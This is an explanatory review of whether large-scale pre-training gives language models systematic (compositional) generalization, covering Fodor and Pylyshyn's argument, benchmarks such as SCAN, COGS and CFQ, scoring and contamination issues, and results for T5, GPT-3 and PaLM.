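# Does large-scale pre-training alone give language models systematic generalization? The evidence from GPT-3, PaLM and their successors

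## What is systematic generalization, and why was scale expected to produce it?

Systematic generalization is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of parts one already knows. Anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can also understand "brown cat" without having heard it before, because they know both words and how English combines an adjective with a noun. Researchers who work on language tasks usually call this ability compositional generalization, and they call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Large language models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how text continues. Around 2020 they began to do well at so many tasks that it raised the question of whether a model acquires systematic generalization merely from more text and more parameters (the adjustable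 numbers that hold what a network has learned).

Productivity, a closely related ability, is the capacity to handle combinations longer than any one has met before. A child who understands "it's raining" and "she knows that it's raining" will eventually understand "he believes that she knows that it's raining", and the series has no obvious end. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests the two abilities separately. The systematicity test gives the model pairs of words that go together naturally but have only appeared separately in its training data. The productivity test trains the model on short sequences and tests it on long ones. The reasons for separating the abilities are both practical and philosophical. Nobody can show that a language contains infinitely many sentences, because nobody lives long enough to use them, but one can check whether a person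 who understands one sentence also understands closely related ones.

Hupkes and colleagues caution that any model that gets an unfamiliar sequence right has presumably built its answer from parts of some kind, so the question is whether its parts and rules are those of the language. A model that had learned "brown dog" as a single unit would handle "the brown dog sleeps" but fail on "brown cat".

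### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The word "systematicity", in this sense, comes from a 1988 attack on connectionism, the program of modeling the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that one doesn't find native speakers who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorize the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds are systematic because thoughts have parts. The thought that John loves the girl contains symbols for John, the girl and loving in a certain arrangement, so anyone who can form it already has everything needed to form the reverse. The networks of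 the day had no such parts. One node might stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but nothing in the design of a network ensured that if it had one, it would have the other. An engineer could wire up both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that enforced systematicity, and the only one they knew was a system of symbols with rules for combining them. A network might run such a system, much as circuitry runs a computer program, but it would then be implementing the symbolic theory, not offering an alternative to it.

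They also objected to how networks learn, and this objection applies directly to language models. Networks, they argued, learn by association, and the strength of an association depends on how often two things have occurred together, regardless of their structure. If networks learn only in this way, they should be good at common combinations and bad at rare ones, which experiments can test.

The argument drew replies at once. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky granted that systematicity comes more or less automatically to symbol systems while networks need ingenuity to achieve it, and he set about working out how they could. Others doubted that people are as systematic as the argument assumes. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that compositional symbols don't guarantee systematicity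 either. A machine that computes over symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing could be able to represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that one can write a grammar with such gaps, for instance by letting only one name stand first. But they argue that symbol systems are systematic by default, because the gaps take an extra clause and the simpler grammar has none. This seems a fair answer, though it makes systematicity a default rather than a guarantee, and training might conceivably give a network the same default.

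Showing that a network behaves systematically does not explain why it does. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, made from two names and one relation. A network that stored the four as a list would behave flawlessly, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and never three. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, compositionality was a property of the representations, a point that *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also stresses. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, hold that modern networks are about as compositional as people when both are held to the same empirical standards, and that this undermines the old argument that the mind uses symbols. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*,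 treat it as an open question whether models that solve compositional tasks do so by compositional means. Most experiments on language models measure behavior, so even perfect scores would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn on their own terms, though frequent failures would mean there was no systematic behavior to explain.

### The models and how researchers use them

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. Most models the public now uses have also gone through post-training, which is further training to follow instructions or to reason at length. This makes it harder to tell what pre-training contributed.

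Researchers can apply a pre-trained model to a particular task in several ways. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Prompt tuning leaves the parameters fixed and learns only a short numerical prefix to the input. In-context learning changes no parameters. The researcher puts a few worked examples, or exemplars, into the input, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, usually supplied between 10 and 100 exemplars and called this the few-shot setting. It also tested the model with a single exemplar, and with an instruction and no exemplar (zero-shot).

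Test items are in-distribution when the experimenter draws them in the same way as the training or prompt examples, and out-of-distribution when they differ from those examples in some chosen respect. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on sentences in which only dogs are brown, more sentences about brown dogs are in-distribution, while a sentence about a brown cat is out-of-distribution. The distinction is harder to draw for a pre-trained model, because the experimenter controls the fine-tuning examples or the prompt but seldom the pre-training text, and hundreds of billions of words of text surely include some about brown cats. Even developers can lose track of what the training text contains. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test sets from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of the overlaps in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

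Much of the evidence from the period comes from three families of models.

- **T5** came from Google in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced it together with its training text, a cleaned-up scrape of the web, which *mT5* (2020) puts at about 750 gigabytes of English. It ranges from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and it treats every task as turning one text into another. One part of the network, the encoder, processes the input and another, the decoder, writes the output. In pre-training it learns to fill gaps in a text.
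- **GPT-3** came from OpenAI in 2020. The name belongs to a model of 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, but Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller ones alongside it, from 125 million parameters up, so that they could see what size did. Each learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.
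- **PaLM**, which Google presented in 2022, has only a decoder, like GPT-3. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, used it in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

### Why larger models looked promising

Earlier neural networks had a poor record on systematic generalization. Networks trained from scratch on small artificial languages, such as the navigation commands in a test set called SCAN, did almost perfectly on random test items but very badly when they had to use a word in combinations absent from their training data. Griffiths and colleagues note that newer network designs alone did not fix this. Increasing size was the obvious thing left to try, and there were good reasons to think it might help.

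Scaling improved language models predictably. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and loss had been falling along a smooth curve (a power law) as developers used more computation for training. Brown and colleagues extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude and found hardly any departure from it. Task performance improved too. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from the same exemplars. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 beat the previous best by 8 percentage points with no exemplars and by 18 with them. Skeptics had earlier seen a doubling of model size add only 1.5 points on this test and judged that further orders of magnitude were "not the path forward".

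The more telling results for systematic generalization came from tasks that were unlikely to appear ready-made in the training text, such as arithmetic, which puts familiar digits in unfamiliar combinations. Given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and anything harder less than a tenth of the time. Memorization explained little or none of GPT-3's success. A search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, in two common ways of writing them, found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake typical of someone actually calculating.

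But GPT-3's accuracy dropped to about 25% with four-digit numbers and to 9 or 10% with five-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues saw this as evidence of at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers. It could equally be evidence against that capacity, since someone who has learned to add column by column does not start failing at the fifth column. GPT-3 scored 21% on problems that combine two operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5), even though every number had a single digit.

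Other results were also mixed. Given an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other". It used the new word in the past tense and in a sensible context, though it added an "h". On analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, against an average of 57% among applicants. It could remove stray punctuation from a word two-thirds of the time, but no model of any size could reverse a word's letters.

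PaLM took the same approach to three times the size of GPT-3. Qiu and colleagues cite the PaLM paper, by Chowdhery and colleagues, and the GPT-3 paper for considerable improvements across a range of language tasks from greater size. They also explain why it mattered whether these gains extended to new combinations. If they did, a larger model with more and better text would be a workable, though expensive, substitute for the special architectures that researchers had been designing to handle such combinations. Otherwise, there was a limit to what scale could do.

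Some of the early doubts came from GPT-3's own developers. Pre-training consists of self-supervised prediction, and Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". One reason they gave was that pre-training weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. This matters for systematic generalization because loss is an average over text that mostly contains ordinary combinations, so it can keep falling while unusual combinations remain as hard as ever. Brown and colleagues were also unsure whether a model given examples in its prompt learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one it saw in training, and they suspected that the answer varies by task.

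### Three readings of "pre-training alone"

Whether pre-training alone is enough depends on what other help the model is allowed. On the strictest reading of "alone", the model is asked a question directly, perhaps with exemplars that show what an answer looks like, and has to answer straight away. Success can then be credited to the model, but failure is harder to interpret because the model may not have understood the task. GPT-3 could do hardly any of the letter puzzles from an instruction alone, but it did several of them passably once it had exemplars.

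A more generous reading allows a prompt that lays out the steps. The parameters remain as pre-training left them, so the word "alone" is still partly justified. Fodor and Pylyshyn supply a good argument for this reading. They point out that people often do better with language when they have more time, or pencil and paper, and infer that these people already had the knowledge but were limited by memory and attention. The same may be true of a model that succeeds only when it can write out its steps. But whoever wrote the prompt may have already broken the problem into parts, and working out how to do that is a large part of the ability in question. How much of this work was done for the model depends on the particular prompt.

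The third reading lets the researcher fine-tune the model on the task and then test it on combinations absent from the fine-tuning examples. This is the loosest sense of "alone", since fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The claim is now that a pre-trained model needs only ordinary fine-tuning, with no special design, to generalize systematically. This is hard to test because either a success or a failure may be due to the fine-tuning examples rather than to pre-training. Brown and colleagues warn that a large model can pick up accidental regularities in a narrow set of examples and then do badly outside it. Prompt tuning avoids some of this risk because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

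In practice, the readings can give different answers about whether scale helps. Qiu and colleagues had models translate sentences into formal expressions of their meaning (semantic parsing) and tested them on new combinations. As the models grew, accuracy after fine-tuning mostly stayed flat or fell, while accuracy with in-context learning rose.

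## How do researchers test whether a model can recombine what it knows?

To test whether a model can handle new combinations, researchers need to know which ones it hasn't seen. They usually take a large set of examples built from a small stock of parts and split it so that every part appears in the training set, but certain combinations appear only in the test set. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with questions about films. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question forms, so an unfamiliar word can't explain a wrong answer. Researchers usually also split the same examples at random for comparison. If a model does well on the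 random split and badly on the other, it has learned the task but has trouble with the new combinations.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) applied this method to the neural networks of the time using SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words. The model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Every command has exactly one correct translation, which someone who knows what each word does can work out. In "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means doing something three times, and "and" joins two sequences in order, so the correct translation is `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`.

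In the "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, along with all the commands that use other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contains the longer commands with "jump". A network that can recombine what it has learned from "jump" and "run twice" should get "jump twice" right. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The best scores were 99.8% on a random test set and 1.2% on the "jump" commands.

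When Lake and Baroni repeated the experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network got 90% right. Networks seem to do better on "turn left" because commands like "walk left" also produce the left-turn action, so it appears throughout the training set, whereas the jump action appears only as the answer to the single word "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up study, links the failure on "jump" to the networks' representation of the word. It does not resemble their representations of verbs they have learned well, so what they have learned about "run" does not carry over.

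This makes it a little unclear what the split measures. A network may fail because it cannot combine "jump" with "twice", or because one example is not enough to show that "jump" is a verb like "run". Lake and Baroni noticed this problem and added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight, accuracy on the remaining commands was 38%, and with 32 it was 88%. They took this gradual improvement as a sign that the networks had no rule for "twice", since a rule would have applied to "jump" straight away. The follow-up study used splits in which every word is familiar from other commands and only an arrangement such as "jump around right" is new. Hupkes and colleagues report that networks generalized considerably better on these splits, though the researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and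 Baroni, argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization.

SCAN's length split tests productivity. The training set has the 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions, and the test set has the 3,920 that take between 24 and 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", for example, takes 25. Lake and Baroni's best network got 21% of the test commands right. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, distinguish producing the right actions from stopping at the right point, and note that networks trained on short outputs tend to stop too soon. When Lake and Baroni made their best network continue to the correct length, its score rose to 60%. Newman and colleagues also point out that the training set has no commands of the form "walk around left thrice", because these take 24 actions by themselves, yet about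 80% of the test commands contain one. A low score could therefore be due to the missing combination or to the longer sequences.

### From commands to sentences

Most later test sets use semantic parsing. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar for a fragment of English whose sentence types make up 70 to 80% of ordinary English sentences. One of their examples is "A cat smiled", for which the correct output is

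`cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`

In words, there is a cat, x_1, and a smiling event, x_2, and x_1 is the one who smiles. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

The COGS training set has 24,155 examples and 21 deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test set ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The verb "bless" appears only in the active voice in training and in the passive in the test set. When a gap depends on a particular word, the training set usually has just one example of that word. Kim and Linzen defend this choice with evidence about how people learn language. Children just under three could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing it eight times in the active, and other studies suggest that people can sometimes learn a word's meaning from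 a single encounter.

Only three of the 21 gaps involve sentence structure. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test. The other two involve nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". The training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and the test sentences have between three and twelve. These three gaps are by far the hardest, and they most resemble what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the other 18, which are word-level, as a matter of learning to fill fixed templates. Each gap has the same number of test sentences, so a model that filled all the templates and failed every structural case would still score 86% on COGS.

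COGS sentences come from a grammar, and some of them are odd ("The hippo decomposed"). GeoQuery consists of questions about American geography that people actually wrote. An example is "what river flows through m0", where m0 stands for the name of a place. The output is

`answer ( intersection ( river , traverse_2 ( m0 ) ) )`

which asks for whatever is both a river and something that passes through m0. It is a small set. The compositional splits that Qiu and colleagues used have about 440 training questions each. In one type of split, no query in the test set has the same skeleton as a query in the training set, once names are removed. In another, the test queries are the longest ones.

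SMCalFlow-CS contains requests to a digital assistant that has two skills, creating calendar events and looking up who works with whom. Nearly all of the roughly 21,000 training requests need only one skill, and the main test consists of requests that need both. An example is "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team". The output is a program, in which the part for "with my team" is

`(Event.attendees_? (AttendeeListHasPeople (FindTeamOf (toRecipient (CurrentUser)))))`

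The split's training set includes 8, 16 or 32 mixed requests, depending on the version, so the model sees a few examples of the skills combined. This is closer to what the developers of a real assistant would face, but it is a less strict test of whether the model can combine the skills on its own.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

The designers of SCAN and COGS chose their gaps by hand. Keysers and colleagues wanted a number for how far the combinations in a test set differ from those in the training set, and a way of making the difference as large as possible. They built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many about films, each paired with a query in the database language SPARQL. A short one is "Was M0 a screenwriter", with the output

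`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

A program generated every question by applying some of 443 rules and recorded which ones it used. The rules are called atoms, and the groups of rules the program applied together are called compounds. In a good split, the training and test sets have nearly the same mix of atoms but very different mixes of compounds.

To compare two mixes, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If an item k makes up a share p_k of the training set and q_k of the test set, the coefficient is

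`C = Σ_k (p_k)^α × (q_k)^(1−α)`

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike and penalizes any difference in frequency. For compounds, α is 0.1. Raising a number to the power 0.1 brings it close to 1 unless it is extremely small, so what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all, and its exact frequency matters much less.

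Suppose that a tiny test set has two question forms and two verbs, in the following proportions.

| Compound | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Did … produce …? | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Who produced …? | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Did … direct …? | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each verb and each question form appears in half of the questions in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For the compounds, the first two rows each contribute 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9, or about 0.06, and the last two each contribute 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9, or about 0.36. These add up to 0.85, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0.85, or 0.15. This is low for two sets that look almost like opposites, because the training set contains a few examples of every compound. With α at 0.5, the divergence would be 0.40. If each set contained only its two common compounds, the divergence would be 1 for either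 value of α. As α approaches 0, the divergence approaches the share of the test compounds that never occur in training.

A computer search then builds the split. It starts with two empty sets and at each step adds an example to one of them, choosing whatever keeps the divergences closest to their targets and occasionally removing an example. The resulting CFQ splits have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7, while a random split has 0 for both. Older methods produced splits with surprisingly low compound divergence, such as 0.008 for a split in which no query pattern appears in both sets. The accuracy of networks without pre-training fell steadily as compound divergence rose, from more than 95% on the random split to less than 20% on the splits with the largest divergence. Compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while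 differences in length explained 11 to 22%.

The method does not depend on the subject matter. Researchers have applied a version of it to GeoQuery, and *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to kitchen videos, with 97 kinds of action and 300 kinds of object as the atoms. Someone must define the atoms, however, which is easy when a program has written the questions and much harder for ordinary text.

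### Scoring the whole answer

Researchers usually score these test sets by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every symbol is right. Long answers are hard to get right under this standard. If a model gets each symbol right with probability 0.90, independently of the rest, it gets a whole 20-symbol answer right only about 12% of the time (0.90^20). At 0.99 per symbol, it does so about 82% of the time. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on single symbols will therefore seem to have gone from failing at the task to doing it well.

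This side effect became central to a dispute about what scale does. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected many tasks, including GPT-3's arithmetic, on which accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If they were right, a flat scaling curve on a test like CFQ would be of little use for predicting how the next larger model would perform.

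Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the choice of score. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. When they used far more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero had a low but measurable accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that giving credit only for exact matches can make steady progress look abrupt. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because some of the jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a series of symbols that must all be right.

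GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% between the two largest models, which suggests that both sides are partly right. If a typical answer has three digits and the errors are independent, accuracy per digit rose from at most 46% to about 93%. That is less dramatic than the original figures but still a large change for one step up in size, and without models of intermediate size we can't tell whether it was gradual.

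Exact match can hide a model's steady improvement, but partial credit can also mislead in tests of recombination. Errors are not spread evenly over an answer, so a model can score well while making no progress on the symbol that matters. In the GeoQuery example above, a model might write `loc_2` instead of `traverse_2`, thereby asking for rivers located in a place rather than rivers that flow through it. Scoring per symbol would give this answer 92%, because eleven of its twelve symbols are right, even though the wrong one is the symbol that shows whether the model has put the question together correctly.

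### What a pre-trained model may already have seen

These splits are designed on the assumption that the model has no training data beyond the training set. That was true of the networks Lake and Baroni tested, but a pre-trained model's web data surely includes sentences with "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, which may explain its success with "The baby liked the hedgehog".

Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky tested whether pre-trained models do well on COGS partly because they have already seen its words. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (2022), they replaced the crucial words with strings that the model could not have met in pre-training, and its accuracy fell. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends the experiment and confirms the result. Pre-trained models did drastically worse with the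 replaced words, while networks without pre-training did about as well as before. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the new strings, because pre-training teaches a model what words usually look like. Even so, the comparison shows that at least part of pre-trained models' advantage on COGS depends on already knowing the words. Whether this counts against them is partly a matter of definition. Knowing from wide reading that nouns can be objects is legitimate linguistic knowledge, but COGS was supposed to test whether a model could work this out for a particular noun without having seen it used that way.

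A model may also have seen the test itself during pre-training. The data for SCAN, COGS and CFQ are all on public websites. Qiu and colleagues thought in 2022 that the output notations were unlikely to occur in pre-training text, but that assumption becomes less safe the longer the data stay online. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that the problem worsens as models grow, because more training text contains more combinations. The divergence measure cannot detect overlap with pre-training text, because it compares the test set only with the training examples that the experimenter supplies.

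### Failures caused by the notation

Earlier exposure makes a model's successes hard to interpret, but its failures can mislead too. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) showed this for COGS, which is meant to test whether a model understands a sentence. COGS scores a formula in one particular notation, although countless other formulas have the same meaning, so a model that gets a combination wrong may still be able to form it.

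Wu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on COGS and changed details of the notation that don't affect meaning. Deleting the "x _" in front of each number raised a network's accuracy from 62 to 81% on sentences whose object is a name the network had seen only in isolation. Frequency seems to be the reason. In the original training outputs, "x" follows a comma about 45,000 times and the most common name, Emma, does so about 4,300 times, so the network strongly tends to write "x" where a name should go.

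The structural gaps had a worse problem. Because the numbers in the formulas are word positions, a deeply nested sentence needs numbers higher than any in the training set, and the network can't handle symbols it has never seen. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which supplied the higher numbers without adding deeper nesting. The networks then beat the best published results on nested clauses. Phrases like "on the plate" posed a similar difficulty when they appeared in subjects, since in training they occurred only with the higher numbers found toward the end of a sentence. No network of this type had made any progress on that gap. Changing a small share of the training examples, by moving some objects to the front of their sentences and scattering the filler word "um" through others, raised one network's score from 0 to about 20%. Wu and colleagues also question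 whether this gap is a fair test. A learner who has seen such phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them, and real languages do have differences of this sort.

Their revised test, ReCOGS, includes these changes and replaces exact match with a score for meaning. An answer is right if consistently renaming its variables and reordering its clauses can produce the correct formula. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` and `table(1) AND sturdy(1)` are equivalent because both describe a sturdy table, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` is wrong because it describes a table and some other thing that is sturdy. ReCOGS also assigns the numbers at random. This made the task harder, so the link between numbers and word positions had been helping the networks in some places while hurting them in others. On sentences like "The cake on the plate burned", the two kinds of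 network that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 13% and 5%, so the notation explained why the scores had been stuck at zero, but the networks still did badly without it.

Changing the notation can also make a test too easy. Some researchers, including Qiu and colleagues, use a version of COGS without variables, in which "A zebra needs to walk" becomes `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Wu and colleagues object that this means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, possibly a different one. The simplified notation doesn't show whether both mentions refer to the same zebra, and keeping track of this is one of the harder parts of understanding a sentence. Qiu and colleagues also tested the original notation and found that it lowered accuracy but hardly changed the effect of model size.

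### Are the tests too simple?

A more recent criticism is that a model could solve these test sets, even fairly, with only part of the ability to recombine what it knows. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, point out that a SCAN command specifies the actions and their order, so the model never has to work out which combination it needs. The parts of a command also hardly affect one another; "walk", for example, produces the same action whatever came before it. Many studies make a test harder mainly by making it longer.

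Their alternative, TranSGrid, is a puzzle on a 6 × 6 board of digits. The model sees a starting board and a target board and must write a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. The ten types of move include shifting a row sideways and rotating a block of four cells, and a later move can undo or obscure an earlier one. Many of the puzzles contain runs of three to five moves that nearly cancel out, leaving only a few cells changed. Any sequence that reaches the target counts as correct, which avoids the problem with exact match.

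Qi and colleagues trained seven models on 30 million boards that take one to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles, 55.3% of the TranSGrid puzzles and 15.8% of the hardest third of those. The middle third is better evidence than the hardest, whose puzzles take nine to twelve moves and are mostly longer than any in training. The middle puzzles take five to eight moves, well within the training range, and the largest model solved only 54% of them. When Qi and colleagues altered the puzzles so that the moves affected separate parts of the board, the model's overall score rose to 78%. When they instead gave the model every move but the last, the score rose to 65%, or to 78% if any of eight attempts could count.

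These were small models trained from scratch on these boards alone. The largest had 88 million parameters, about a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, so the scores cannot show whether pre-training on text would have helped. It is also debatable whether TranSGrid is a better test of systematic generalization or also tests something else, because finding a route to a target is a search problem. Someone who understands every turn of a Rubik's cube may still be unable to solve one. The criticism of the older tests holds either way, because a model could master SCAN and still be unable to choose a useful combination for itself.

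Xu and colleagues instead show the model all the examples and ask it to state the rule. This avoids the problem of earlier exposure, since the test doesn't depend on which combinations are new. The input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars in which each letter controls four cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and writes a program that produces the grids from the strings.

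The score depends on how compactly the program describes the examples. The program's total is the number of letters and cells in its entries, plus 20 for every grid it gets wrong. A program that uses the rule needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells, for a total of 8 × 5 = 40. A program that only lists the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, for a total of 16 × 20 = 320. The score runs from 0, for a total of 320 or more, to 100, for a total of 40.

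OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 96 when the first letter controlled the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. It averaged 57 when the letters controlled square blocks, 27 when they controlled columns, and less than 1 when they controlled randomly chosen cells. In principle all four versions are equally easy, because comparing two strings that differ in a single letter shows which cells that letter controls. The models seem to have relied on the rule looking natural when written out line by line. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. They had also gone through post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence of what pre-training does.

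The idea of writing out the rules is older than this test. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues trained a network to propose sets of rules and used a conventional program to check each set against the examples. Given enough time to search, the system solved SCAN perfectly, and once it had found the right rules, command length did not affect its accuracy. Nye and colleagues used the rules to get answers, whereas Xu and colleagues treat them as evidence of what the model has understood.

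How good that evidence is depends on whether models that can follow a rule can also state it. The models can probably program well enough, because four that were given the rule in plain English wrote a correct program at least 98% of the time. But when Xu and colleagues showed models half of the examples and asked for the remaining grids directly, the scores differed from those for stating the rule. With letters that controlled columns, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 53% of the unseen grids right but scored 0 for its rules. A model that fails to state a rule may still be able to follow it, just as most people speak their own language correctly without being able to write down its grammar. A correct program is much stronger evidence than a failure, because anyone can check it by running it on every possible input.

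## Did larger pre-trained models recombine better?

In the GPT-3 and PaLM period, larger models usually recombined better when they worked from examples in the prompt, but mostly not when researchers fine-tuned them. Earlier experiments on smaller models had shown that pre-training itself helps, and their results explain part of this pattern.

### What pre-training added

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, fine-tuned two copies of T5-small (60 million parameters), one pre-trained and one not, on SCAN and CFQ. They also fine-tuned the larger versions of T5. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right. The "high divergence" rows are averages over three splits built to have high compound divergence.

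| Split | Small, no pre-training | Small | Base | Large | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 1.4 | 84.1 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| SCAN, length | 19.4 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| SCAN, high divergence | 0.9 | 6.9 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| CFQ, high divergence | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 40.9 |

Pre-training practically solved "add jump", the split on which Lake and Baroni's networks had scored about 1%. Ordinary pre-training nearly matched the best networks designed specifically for such splits. It also helped on CFQ, while some of the specialized designs did not. CGPS, a network that processes each word's identity separately from the command's structure, scored 98.8% on "add jump" but 7.1% on CFQ, a third of what T5-small scored without pre-training.

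The other rows are less encouraging. On CFQ, a model with 180 times as many parameters scored only 13 percentage points higher, and almost all of that gain came before the last increase in size. On SCAN's length split, pre-training roughly halved T5-small's score, and the largest model did worst. Furrer and colleagues were unsure whether pre-training harms a model's ability to build longer answers. When they broke down one of the CFQ splits by length, pre-training helped only with sentences no longer than those in the training set. On longer sentences, accuracy was zero with or without pre-training.

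They suggested that pre-training mainly helps a model swap similar words and phrases, because it gives them similar representations. This fits the earlier finding that networks without pre-training represented "jump" poorly, since a model pre-trained on a lot of English already represents "jump" much like "run" and "walk". It also fits the smaller gains on splits that require swapping a whole phrase. When "around right" was the new combination, pre-training raised T5-small's score from 5% to only 32%, and the 11-billion-parameter model reached 49%.

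*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pre-training doesn't have to be in English to help with English commands. A model trained only to translate German into French scored 83% on COGS after fine-tuning, against 63% for the same network trained from scratch. CodeT5, which was pre-trained mostly on computer code, also scored 83%, as did the ordinary T5 of the same size. That network scored 32% without pre-training and 16% after pre-training on protein sequences. Swapping similar words can't be the whole explanation, since it would require pre-training in English. Orhan concluded that the benefit is broad but not universal, and that it probably doesn't come mainly from such swaps.

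The results for individual SCAN splits fit the word-swapping explanation better. On "add jump", pre-training on English raised the T5-base network's score from 0 to 94%, while pre-training on code raised it to only 5%, and on multilingual text, less than 5% of it English, to 10%. Code helped much more on "around right", raising the score from 18 to 62%. Knowing the particular words seems to matter when one word has to replace another, but models also learn something more general from text and code that they don't learn from protein sequences. The German-to-French model's score of 63% on "add jump" is hard to explain with any simple account.

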